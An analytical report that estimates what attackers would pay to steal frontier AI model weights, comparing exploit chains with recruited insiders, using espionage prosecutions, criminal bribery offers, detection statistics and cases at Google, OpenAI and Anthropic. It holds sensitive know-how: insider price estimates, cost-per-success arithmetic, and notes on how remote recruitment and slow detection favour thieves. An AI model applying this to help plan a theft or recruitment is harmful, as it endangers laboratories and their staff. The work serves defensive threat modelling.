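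Defenders could reverse a fall in the cost of exploit chains. Apple says its recent protections make working exploits harder and slower to develop, though it has an interest in saying so. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google's security products business, expects developers to build AI flaw-finding into their own work and eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, after a dangerous transition. If he is right, chains could be cheap for a few years and then cost more than they do now.

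## What a recruited employee costs in money and time

Exploit brokers publish price lists, but nobody publishes one for spies, so the evidence on what they cost comes from prosecutions, a US Defense Department study of Americans who spied, and the offers criminals make to employees. Most of the sums are far below the price of a good zero-day, but they were for something other than model weights and don't include most of what the recruiter spent.

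### What states have paid

Ames and Hanssen worked for Moscow. The other cases in the table involve Chinese intelligence officers or buyers linked to China.

| Source | Sum | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames, CIA | About $2.5 million | 1985–1994 | Life in prison |
| Robert Hanssen, FBI | About $600,000 in cash and diamonds, with $800,000 more promised | 1979–2001, with breaks | Life in prison |
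| Ron Rockwell Hansen, formerly Defense Intelligence Agency | More than $800,000 | Four years | 10 years |
| Jerry Chun Shing Lee, formerly CIA | $100,000 offered; hundreds of thousands of dollars in cash deposits | 2010–2013 | 19 years |
| A relative of Alexander Ma, formerly CIA | $50,000 | Three days of meetings in 2001 | Relative has died; Ma received 10 years |
| Korbein Schultz, Army analyst | About $42,000 | May 2022 to March 2024 | 7 years |
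| Jinchao Wei, Navy sailor | More than $12,000 | 18 months | 16 years 8 months |
| Michael Schena, State Department | At least $10,000 | April 2022 to February 2025 | 4 years |
| Jian Zhao, Army sergeant | At least $10,000 | November 2021 to March 2025 | Pleaded guilty; faces up to 10 years |

The FBI puts Hanssen's compensation at more than $1.4 million, but that includes the $800,000 his handlers said they were keeping for him in a Russian bank. Ames's $2.5 million would be worth roughly $6 million today.

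Averaged over the time each man spied, the payments came to nearly $24,000 a month for Ames, about $17,000 for Hansen (whose total comes from Courthouse News), about $1,900 for Schultz and less than $700 for Wei. Access explains much of the difference. Ames could tell Moscow which Soviet officials were working for the CIA. Wei sold about 60 technical manuals for Navy ships, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*, for an average of roughly $200 each. Schultz provided at least 92 documents, according to the Justice Department, for an average of about $460 each.

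Several of the sums are uncertain. The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Espionage* describes Lee's cash deposits but does not say that all the money came from Chinese intelligence, and Lee told the FBI that he never handed over the secret document found on his thumb drive. Schena collected $10,000 in a Peruvian hotel after more than two years of selling information, but the Justice Department's *Department of State employee sentenced for transmitting national defense information* gives no total for the earlier payments. Zhao sold a set of hard drives for $10,000 and agreed to forfeit $17,500, but JNS's *US Army sergeant pleads guilty in scheme to sell military info* reports that agents also seized about $30,000 in cash at his home.

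The payments to former officers are a poor guide to the price of weights. Ma's relative had left the CIA in 1983 and still had secrets worth $50,000 in 2001, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*. He could sell what he remembered, but an attacker who wants weights needs the file itself, and therefore needs someone who works at the laboratory now or who copied it before leaving.

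### Most spies earned little or nothing

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for a Defense Department research centre, covers far more cases. It uses public sources to compile data on 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. The payment figures below are shares of those whose payment is known, and the recruitment figures are shares of those known to have either volunteered or been recruited.

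| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Under $10,000 | 19% | 21% | 8% |
| $10,000 to $99,999 | 28% | 12% | 18% |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| $1 million or more | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |

The 68 percent figure is a poor guide to how many recent spies cost their handlers nothing. Across all three periods, about half of the unpaid spies never passed anything on because the authorities stopped them first, and many of those had wanted money. Jeffrey Charlton, a retired Lockheed engineer, asked undercover FBI agents for $100,000 and was sentenced to two years in prison. Another quarter of the unpaid spied out of loyalty to a cause or another country and didn't seek payment. It is unknown whether 17 of the 67 people in the latest group were paid. If all 17 were, the unpaid share would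 fall to about half.

Among the 16 people who began after 1989 and are known to have received money, the typical total was between $10,000 and $100,000. The later cases of Schultz and Wei fit that pattern. Only four of the 209 people made $1 million or more, and all four began before 1990. They include Ames but not Hanssen, presumably because Hanssen never collected the money in the Russian bank.

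Foreign intelligence services recruited only 16 of the 66 recent spies whose route into espionage is known. Another 11 came in through friends or relatives, and 39 volunteered. In a later case, former Army sergeant Joseph Schmidt volunteered sensitive information to Chinese intelligence in an attempt to move to China, according to the Justice Department's *Former JBLM Sergeant sentenced to four years in prison* (2025).

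The typical American spy cost the foreign service little to find, which helps explain the low sums paid. An attacker targeting a specific laboratory may instead have to pay to recruit an employee, which is slower and less common.

### What criminals offer

Criminals state their prices more openly than intelligence services, but their offers don't show what they actually paid. In ITPro's *'The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore'*, researchers at TrendAI describe a market on Telegram and hacking forums, with brokers and referral bonuses. Buyers offered social media staff $1,000 to $7,000 to lift an account ban, and one offered $1,000 a day for a FedEx employee who could enter false tracking information. Credentials for one government-linked platform cost a few hundred dollars. In 2024, T-Mobile and Verizon employees shared text messages offering them $300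 for each customer's number they transferred to a criminal's SIM card.

These offers, and the $3,000 to $15,000 Underhill found for access to banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, are for a single action or a login. The better-documented cases below involve more than that.

| Case | Sum | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2020 | $1 million promised | The employee reported the offer; the FBI arrested the recruiter |
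| BBC journalist, 2025 | 15 percent, then 25 percent, of any ransom, with a deposit of about $55,000 | He refused |
| Brazilian IT worker, 2025 | About $2,800, according to police | Police arrested him |
| Coinbase support agents, 2024–25 | $200 per photographed customer record, according to a lawsuit | Criminals obtained data on about 69,000 customers; the company fired the agents |
| CrowdStrike employee, 2025 | $25,000, according to the hackers | The security company fired him and cut off his access |

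The Tesla offer is the closest to what an attacker might propose to a laboratory employee, because it was $1 million for one act. Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian visitor, wanted the employee to put malicious software on the company's network so that his associates could steal data and demand a ransom. According to the Justice Department's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*, he would have paid only after the employee had done it. Dark Reading's *Russian Man Pleads Guilty in Thwarted Tesla Hack* reports that the employee told the company, which contacted the FBI. Associated Press' *Russian man pleads guilty to ransomware plot against Tesla* (2021) notes that Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in March 2021 and that the attack never happened. The case shows that criminals were willing to promise $1 million and that this wasn't enough for that employee.

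The offer to the BBC journalist Joe Tidy was nominally larger. The gang hoped for a ransom in the tens of millions, so his quarter would have been worth millions of dollars. But he would have received most of that only if the BBC paid. Tidy explains in *'You'll never need to work again'* that the criminals also wrongly assumed he had high-level access to the BBC's systems, so they might have paid $55,000 for very little if he had accepted.

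The $25,000 in the CrowdStrike case is the hackers' claim, and the company said nobody had breached its systems. The Coinbase figure is an allegation by lawyers suing the outsourcing company that employed some of the agents. Coinbase confirmed the bribery, refused to pay a $20 million ransom and estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million.

An insider in Brazil sold access for less than $3,000, and it led to a loss of about $100 million. An insider's price evidently depends much more on what that person earns and fears than on what the buyer stands to gain. A laboratory therefore can't assume that the high value of its weights protects them from bribery, or that an attacker would have to offer anything close to that value.

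### Who is missing from the record

Almost everyone in these cases got caught or reported the offer. A source who copied something valuable and was never suspected appears in no court file, and leaving out such sources could make the prices here too high or too low. Large sums are hard to hide, so well-paid spies may be easier to catch. But a competent service presumably takes the most care over its most valuable sources, who may also be the best paid.

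Undercover FBI agents paid some of the recorded prices. Brian Orr, a former Air Force computer engineer, sold two thumb drives of satellite network data for $5,000 to an agent he took for a Chinese representative. The price is evidence of what Orr would accept, but no foreign service has shown that it would pay that much.

Refusals leave even less trace. The Seattle Times' *Ex-Army sergeant gets 7 years for selling military secrets to Chinese conspirator* reports that Schultz tried and failed to recruit a fellow intelligence analyst. The attempt became public only because the FBI had caught Schultz. Hansen exposed himself by trying to recruit a second Defense Intelligence Agency officer. Without a count of refusals, nobody can work out how many approaches it takes to recruit one person.

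The gang's spokesman told Tidy he would be surprised how many employees agree, but the spokesman was trying to close a deal. A survey by the British fraud-prevention body Cifas, cited by ITPro, found that one in eight people in Britain had sold company logins or knew someone who had. Dozens of people can know the same seller, so the share who have sold logins themselves could be much smaller.

### What a laboratory researcher has to lose

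An economist would call the lowest sum a person will accept their reservation price. For someone who cares only about money and freedom, it has to cover the expected loss from being caught:

**lowest acceptable payment = chance of being caught × (pay lost + equity lost + value of liberty)**

Frontier laboratories pay far more than the US Navy. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, though a few very large awards may pull that average well above what most employees receive. *Business Insider* found an average base salary of about $292,000 for 29 OpenAI technical staff in visa filings from early 2025.

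The first column below rounds the salary to $300,000 and assumes that a researcher who is caught loses four years of stock awards and spends seven years in prison, about the length of the sentences given to Schultz and to Peter Williams, the manager who sold Trenchant's exploits. The second column covers the same researcher with no stock left to lose, perhaps because they are about to leave. The third covers a contractor with an assumed salary of $120,000 and no stock. All three use an invented value of $250,000 for each year of liberty, in addition to lost pay.

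| | Researcher | Researcher with no stock at stake | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay lost over seven years | $2,100,000 | $2,100,000 | $840,000 |
| Equity lost | $6,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Value of liberty | $1,750,000 | $1,750,000 | $1,750,000 |
| **Total at stake** | **$9,850,000** | **$3,850,000** | **$2,590,000** |
| Lowest payment at a 10% chance of being caught | $985,000 | $385,000 | $259,000 |
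| At 30% | $2,955,000 | $1,155,000 | $777,000 |
| At 60% | $5,910,000 | $2,310,000 | $1,554,000 |

At a 30 percent chance of being caught, the researcher would want $2,955,000, about 70 times what Schultz received. The calculation ignores tax, fines and whatever the researcher could earn after prison, and it assumes they keep the payment if caught. If a court would confiscate it, they would benefit only if they weren't caught. The chance of that is 70 percent, so they would want $2,955,000 divided by 0.7, or $4.2 million.

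Stock is the largest part of the researcher's price, so the price drops sharply when the researcher has none to lose. Herbig's cases suggest this matters in practice. Charlton took classified documents with him when he retired on terms he resented. Orr kept satellite data after the Air Force withdrew his access. A laboratory that cuts off access the day someone resigns may still be too late if that person has already copied files.

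Wealth should push the price up further, because $3 million means less to someone who already holds $20 million in stock than to someone with a mortgage and no savings. A rich researcher might refuse sums several times as large as those in the table.

In the invented example, the employee route cost $4.5 million per success. If the $200,000 per attempt covers only the recruiter's own expenses and the employee receives a further $2,955,000 on delivery, as Kriuchkov proposed, the cost rises to about $7.5 million, more than twice the $3.5 million for the exploit chain. With the contractor, it would be about $5.3 million, provided that the contractor could reach the weights.

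### The recruit's own arithmetic

The formula depends on what the recruit believes about the risk, and most of the people in the court cases can't have held the beliefs it requires. If Schultz earned $50,000 a year and valued his liberty at the same $250,000 a year, seven years in prison cost him $2.1 million. Taking $42,000 makes sense only if he thought the chance of being caught was 2 percent or less, and he may not have weighed the risk that way.

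The Navy had recently trained Wei to spot foreign recruiters, and he told a friend that the contact was obviously asking him to commit espionage. The friend suggested deleting the contact. Wei began spying the next day. He later read a Justice Department press release about another sailor convicted of the same crime.

People who underestimate the risk are the most likely to accept a low offer, and an attacker who approaches enough people will probably find some. A researcher with $9.85 million at stake who put the risk at 2 percent would need only $197,000. A laboratory therefore has to worry about its least careful employee, who may accept far less than the multi-million-dollar figures that apply to a careful one.

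The other objection to the calculation is that recruits may have motives besides money. Those who act on convictions of the kind Nevo described, or who want to hurt an employer, gain something from the theft itself, so the attacker can pay them that much less. If the researcher in the table valued the cause at more than $2,955,000, the payment could be zero. Pressure on a recruit's relatives also lowers the payment needed, because the recruit then stands to lose something by refusing.

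Herbig gives some idea of how common these motives are. She assigned each person a main motive, in some cases the only one.

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Divided loyalties means putting another country or cause first, and ingratiation means wanting to please someone. Only seven of the 67 people in the latest group were motivated by money alone, so a calculation based only on pay and prison would be wrong for most of them.

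The information about motives comes from public sources, and Herbig warns that spies tend to justify themselves after their arrest. The rise she reports in divided loyalties as a motive is also partly due to the kinds of case she counts, since the latest group includes more people who leaked secrets or broke export laws.

Coercion wasn't the main motive for any of the 141 Americans who began spying after 1979. This is less reassuring about laboratories than about Americans in general, because laboratories employ people with families in many countries. Some governments can threaten a relative at home far more easily than they can threaten anyone in California, and an employee who gives in to such a threat has good reason to keep quiet about it.

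### The recruiter's time and the people who refuse

The time from first contact to spying varies widely. Wei took nine days. Schena's online contacts began in April 2022, and the first classified documents that prosecutors say he photographed date from October 2024, two and a half years later. Courthouse News reports that Hansen made 40 trips to China in about five years. Kriuchkov spent more than five weeks on the one employee he tried to recruit and got nothing.

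The cost of each case includes wages for whoever works on it, for as long as it lasts. Prosecutors alleged in 2025 that Liren Lai, a Chinese intelligence recruiter, had recruited Yuance Chen in 2021 to help with operations against the US Navy. The Maritime Executive's *FBI Arrests Two Chinese Nationals for Spying on the U.S. Navy* (2025) mentions one payment from those years, $10,000 in cash for an undisclosed recipient. If two people worked for most of four years, their wages would have been many times that payment.

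In the table below, a recruiter costs $210,000 a year, which is RAND's estimate for an exploit developer. The first row is Wei's nine days of full-time work. The last is a recruiter working quarter-time for 28 months, the time Schena's contacts took to get from first contact to the payment in Peru. The other columns divide the cost of an approach by the share of people who agree. The one-in-50 share matches the 2 percent doubt that Nevo's imaginary chief executive had about each employee.

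| Full-time work per approach | Cost per approach | One in 5 agrees | One in 20 agrees | One in 50 agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine days | $5,200 | $26,000 | $104,000 | $259,000 |
| Three months | $52,500 | $262,500 | $1,050,000 | $2,625,000 |
| Seven months | $122,500 | $612,500 | $2,450,000 | $6,125,000 |

These figures are probably too high for any given share, because most people who refuse do so early and take up less of the recruiter's time. They also leave out travel, supervisors and analysts. Even so, a recruiter could easily spend more on finding a willing person than on paying them. Wei was paid $12,000, less than half the cost of approaching five people for nine days each.

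Criminals spend much less on each attempt. The gang that tried to recruit Tidy at the BBC lost patience after three days. Such short attempts suit a gang that can try another company next week, but they suit a weight thief badly, because only a few dozen people at a laboratory may be able to copy the weights, and each refusal leaves one fewer to approach.

A refusal can also end the attempt if the person reports it. Suppose that one person in ten agrees, half of those who refuse report the approach, and the first report stops the operation. Of every 100 people, ten would agree and 45 would report it, so the recruiter's chance of success is at most 10 in 55, or 18 percent, however many people they are willing to approach. If only a tenth of those who refused reported it, the limit would be 53 percent. Laboratories don't publish how often their staff receive such offers or how often staff report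 them.

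## What each route risks if it is discovered

Hackers whose intrusion is discovered lose exploits, servers and tools, but they usually stay free. A recruited employee who is caught may go to prison while the recruiter is safe in another country. The employee already demands a higher payment because of that risk, so adding it to the attacker's "loss if caught" would count it twice.

### What hackers lose

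In 2023 Kaspersky found spyware on its employees' iPhones from a campaign called Operation Triangulation. Apple patched the four zero-days the campaign had used, so the attackers could no longer use that chain against any iPhone with the update. A new zero-click iPhone chain would cost $5 million to $7 million at Crowdfense's advertised prices.

That lost access can be worth more than the exploits. Suppose a state uses an $800,000 chain against 20 organisations, and regaining access by other means would cost $200,000 for each. If one laboratory finds the chain and the vendors patch it, the state loses $4 million of access as well as the $800,000 chain. The table applies this to the state in the invented example, which spends $200,000 per attempt and succeeds 40 percent of the time.

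| Cost per success for the state (invented figures) | 10% chance of being caught | 50% chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if caught: $1 million | $750,000 | $1,750,000 |
| Loss if caught: $4.8 million | $1,700,000 | $6,500,000 |

The employee route would cost the same state $4 million per success, or $4.5 million including a share of its recruiters' fixed costs. The bottom right-hand figure is well above both, so at that price the state would do better to recruit an employee.

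An intruder who uses an n-day or a stolen password has much less to lose than one who uses a zero-day chain, because the flaw is already public and the password works at only one company. The claim that hacking is nearly free of risk fits those cheap intrusions better than the expensive chains an attacker might need against a well-defended laboratory.

In March 2025 US prosecutors charged eight employees of i-Soon, the Chinese contractor whose price list had leaked, along with two Chinese police officers. All ten were at large, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information about them. An indictment like this limits where the hackers can travel, but it doesn't stop them from working.

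Hackers who leave home give up much of that protection. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan in July 2025 at the request of the United States, which accuses him of hacking American researchers for Chinese intelligence. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague from a parked car. The Netherlands expelled the four but kept their equipment, which linked them to operations in other countries.

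Governments also punish each other. In April 2021, the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and sanctioned six Russian technology companies, partly over SolarWinds. Russia kept hacking, so it could evidently bear the penalty.

### How long each goes unnoticed

Mandiant, the Google subsidiary that investigates breaches, reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the intrusions it investigated in 2025 went undiscovered for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Victims discovered 52 percent of the intrusions themselves, up from 43 percent in 2024. They learned of the rest from others, such as the police, a security company or the attackers.

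The 14-day median is a poor guide to espionage because it includes ransomware gangs, which announce themselves when they demand money. For espionage, and for North Koreans who got IT jobs under false identities, the median was 122 days. Mandiant also sees only intrusions that someone eventually noticed, so the true median must be longer if many are never found.

The same gap affects what we know about spies, and some of those who were caught had been active for decades.

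| Case | Route | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Victor Manuel Rocha, US diplomat who worked for Cuba | Human | More than 40 years |
| Robert Hanssen, FBI | Human | 22 years, with breaks |
| Ana Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency | Human | About 16 years |
| Volt Typhoon, Chinese intrusions into US infrastructure | Remote | At least five years in some networks |
| Operation Triangulation | Remote | About four years |
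| Brickstorm, malware linked to the group UNC5221 | Remote | 393 days on average |
| SolarWinds | Remote | About 14 months |

Human sources seem to always get caught mostly because we hear only about the ones who were. The cases of Schultz, Wei and Charlton are also extreme, since Schultz and Wei lasted less than two years and Charlton never reached a real buyer.

Rocha was useful to Cuba for as long as he kept reporting, which was decades, but a source at a laboratory may only have to copy one file once. Detection protects the weights only if it comes before the copying is finished. If the laboratory finds out a month later, the source may go to prison, but the attacker still has the weights.

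### Xu Yanjun and the risk to recruiters

Xu Yanjun is the clearest example of a recruiter who was himself punished for an approach. He was an officer in the Jiangsu branch of China's Ministry of State Security, and he used false names and a university as cover to get to know engineers at foreign aviation companies. In 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation gave a talk at a university in Nanjing at his invitation, and Xu paid the engineer $3,500 and travel expenses.

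In early 2018 Xu asked the engineer for details of GE Aviation's engine technology. The company was by then working with the FBI, so the engineer's replies were part of an investigation. Xu agreed to meet the engineer in Belgium, where police arrested him on 1 April 2018. Belgium extradited him that October, and he became the first Chinese intelligence officer brought to the United States from abroad to stand trial. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him in November 2021, and a year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

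Xu served six years and eight months before going home in a November 2024 prisoner exchange between China and the United States, along with Ji Chaoqun, a source he had recruited in Chicago. At the $210,000 a year used earlier for a recruiter, that much lost work comes to about $1.4 million. This is less than the $2 million loss assumed for the employee route in the invented example, but it leaves out the exposure of Xu's contacts and methods.

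In October 2018 prosecutors charged two other officers from the Jiangsu branch, six hackers and two employees of a French engine manufacturer's office in China over a related campaign against aviation companies. None of the ten is publicly known to have stood trial in the United States. The campaign used both hackers and insiders, but the officer who went to prison was the one who had travelled to Europe to meet a source.

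Many recruiters now avoid the trip by making contact online, as Wei's and Schultz's handlers did. *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm* (Quinn, 2026) reports that a federal grand jury indicted Igor D'iu in November. Prosecutors allege that unidentified people recruited him over Telegram to collect information about the employees of a technology and defence company. If the allegation is true, whoever gave the orders put only a hired man at risk.

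Recruiting the employee from abroad can make that route much cheaper. If the loss from discovery in the invented example fell from $2 million to $50,000, the cost per success would fall from $4.5 million to about $1.6 million, less than half that of the exploit chain. A recruiter who never meets the employee may find it harder to win their trust, but even if the chance of success halved to 10 percent, each success would cost $3.15 million, still below the chain's $3.5 million.

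A recruiter still risks a refusal even from abroad. A laboratory that learns of an approach can warn its staff, check who has been reading what, and tighten its network. In the Tesla case, a single report ended the operation.

### Linwei Ding and the Google documents

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs large AI models. As far as the charges show, they didn't include any model weights.

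About three weeks after the first upload, a young Chinese technology company offered to make him chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in China and told investors there that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google didn't notice the copying as it happened. Ding resigned on 26 December 2023, and three days later Google's security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing, according to The Wire China. They then found the uploads in his activity logs. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload and nearly eight since the last. The indictment alleged that he had bypassed Google's software for preventing leaks of confidential data, and that a colleague had scanned his badge to make it look as though he was in the office.

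In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Unlike trade secret theft, economic espionage requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his finding that the evidence didn't establish that Ding intended or knew of such a benefit when he copied the files. Ding applied for a Chinese government talent programme only in late 2023, months after the last upload.

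Judge Chhabria sentenced Linwei Ding on 1 September to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a brazen theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Reports of his fine differ. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500. Ding is appealing.

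Other engineers have received similar sentences. Peter Kim was sentenced to eight months in prison for taking secrets from the chip company Broadcom and using them at a Chinese start-up (US Department of Justice, *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*). Anthony Levandowski, who took files from Google's self-driving car project before joining Uber, was sentenced to 18 months in 2020 for what the judge called the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. He also had to pay $756,499 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice. President Trump pardoned him before he served any of the sentence.

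These punishments are much lighter than the seven years in prison assumed earlier when estimating what a laboratory employee would want to be paid. The table repeats that calculation with one year and the other assumptions unchanged.

| | Researcher | Researcher with no stock at stake | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total at stake, seven years in prison | $9,850,000 | $3,850,000 | $2,590,000 |
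| Total at stake, one year in prison | $6,550,000 | $550,000 | $370,000 |
| Lowest payment at a 30% chance of being caught, seven years | $2,955,000 | $1,155,000 | $777,000 |
| Lowest payment at a 30% chance of being caught, one year | $1,965,000 | $165,000 | $111,000 |

The shorter sentence matters little to the researcher with $6 million of stock, who would still face most of the same losses if caught. For the other two, it cuts the lowest payment they would accept by about 85 percent. But an employee who knowingly sold weights to a foreign government could face the espionage charge, which carries up to 15 years on each count. The low figures therefore apply mainly to someone who sells to a company or believes the buyer is one.

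Ding's case is weaker evidence about recruitment, because the public record doesn't show that an intelligence service recruited him, and he pursued his own business in China. His case does suggest how long a trusted employee can copy documents unnoticed, although a few hundred documents are far easier to overlook than terabytes of weights.

Penalties on those who might have benefited came later, in October 2026, when the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). They include his own company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, so part of this penalty also falls on him.

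### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, over a hidden audio recorder. He has pleaded not guilty and the case hasn't gone to trial, so everything that follows about his conduct is an allegation.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the device behind a television in an executive conference room on about 30 September. The company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report relaying the *Financial Times*, adds that staff found it during a routine check.

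Two days is fast, but it covers only the discovery of that device. Prosecutors later said that Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including dozens of meetings from three weeks in September. If that is right, the recording had gone unnoticed for weeks before the check. OpenAI says that nobody took model weights, source code or customer data (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*).

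The indictment of 27 October charges him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that he isn't charged with stealing trade secrets or economic espionage.

Prosecutors do not allege that any outside sponsor directed the engineer, but CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports their claims that a member of the Saudi royal family urged him to join an AI project in the kingdom, and that a Saudi military official paid for his wife and baby to fly home after his arrest. Prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both. His lawyers say there is no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.

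Judge Alex Tse first ordered the engineer in the OpenAI recording device case held in jail as a flight risk. Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) reports that the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, and that Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials, left the United States before prosecutors could charge him. His former colleague Ahmad Abouammo stayed, and a jury convicted him in 2022.

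On 24 November Tse changed his mind and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and an order to stay in Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that the defence had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan stole trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't finished, so further charges remain possible.

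Alfozan earned $385,000 a year and had received a $2.2 million stock grant, which is relevant to the earlier estimate of what employees have to lose. Prosecutors say he told the Saudi royal he wouldn't leave until his stock vested. If their account is true, the stock kept him at the company but did not deter him from recording its meetings.

### What former officials told Congress

In the two AI cases, Google's first warning was a tip and OpenAI's was a physical device it found. Neither came from monitoring what employees copied or recorded. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

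If they are right, a state with good tradecraft may be less likely to be caught on either route than past prosecutions suggest. But their testimony is a judgement about the agencies rather than a measurement, and it doesn't show how many thefts the agencies missed. The indictments of Alfozan and D'iu later that year show that the FBI does pursue such cases, but the Alfozan investigation followed a discovery by the company.

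### Why attackers price exposure differently

The most a criminal can lose is their freedom, and that risk depends mostly on where they live. Egor Kriuchkov travelled to the United States to recruit the Tesla employee and spent about ten months in custody before a court sentenced him to time served. A gang that makes its offers online from a country that won't extradite its members risks losing little more than an account and a deposit.

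Attacking a prominent victim can be riskier for a criminal group. After the DarkSide gang's ransomware shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021, the US government recovered about $2.3 million of the ransom and offered up to $10 million for information on the gang's leaders. The gang said it had lost access to its servers and was closing. Stealing a frontier model might draw a similar response, so a criminal group shouldn't expect the risk to be as low as when it attacks an ordinary business.

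A company has more to lose than most criminals because it has assets that a court can reach. In 2011, Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine manufacturer, recruited an engineer at a subsidiary of American Superconductor to obtain the American company's turbine control software. American Superconductor discovered the theft when its staff found the software running on a Sinovel turbine. The engineer received a year in an Austrian jail. A US jury convicted Sinovel in 2018, and it paid a $1.5 million fine and a $57.5 million settlement.

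If the loss from being caught in the invented example is that $59 million, the employee route rises to about $90 million per success. That is still less than the nearly $200 million Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra, so the theft could look profitable by this estimate. But a company that has stolen a model can't sell it openly without risking discovery, as happened to Sinovel. The incentive to steal is stronger for a company that has its government's protection and doesn't need American customers, banks or suppliers.

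A state can accept arrests and sanctions as a routine part of its operations. It can pay a jailed officer's family, negotiate an exchange and replace expelled diplomats. A rare exploit or a well-placed source is harder to replace, so the risk of losing one may make a state more cautious than a criminal who has neither.

If a failed attempt put the laboratory on guard and halved the next intrusion's chance of success, the state's cost per success in the invented example would double from $750,000 to $1.5 million. A refused approach to an employee could do this as easily as a discovered intrusion, so a clumsy recruiter can make hacking more expensive too.

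## How far each purchase gets an attacker towards the weights

A hijacked laptop or a bribed help-desk worker gives the attacker only a foothold, so a fair comparison of the two routes has to include the cost of getting from there to a complete copy of the weights.

### What RAND counted as a success

The experts RAND consulted counted any step that brought an attacker closer to the weights as a success, so an expert who thought a bribe would probably succeed meant only that it would probably be a useful step. If a theft takes four such steps and each has an 80 percent chance of success, the whole theft has a 41 percent chance. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the whole theft has about a 6 percent chance.

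The estimates also assume an easier target than a frontier laboratory should be. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only the most widely available protections. They assumed a stronger defence only when judging a technique aimed at that defence, such as breaking into secure hardware. Each estimate is for the most capable attacker in its category. Because OC3 includes both ten outside professionals and an insider acting alone, a high score there may mostly reflect what the insider could do.

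But each estimate covers a single operation, and a state may run many. If each operation has an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64 percent. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so estimates based on public cases may be too low for states.

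A foothold can be of little use to an attacker who wants the weights. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key let them use Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and they never reached the weights.

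Suppose the success rates in the invented example, 20 percent for the employee and 40 percent for the exploit chain, are only the chances of getting a foothold. If the later steps cost nothing extra, the average cost of getting the weights by each route is its cost per foothold divided by the chance of getting from that foothold to the weights.

- A chain that lands on an ordinary laptop, with a 25 percent chance of finishing, costs $14 million per stolen copy.
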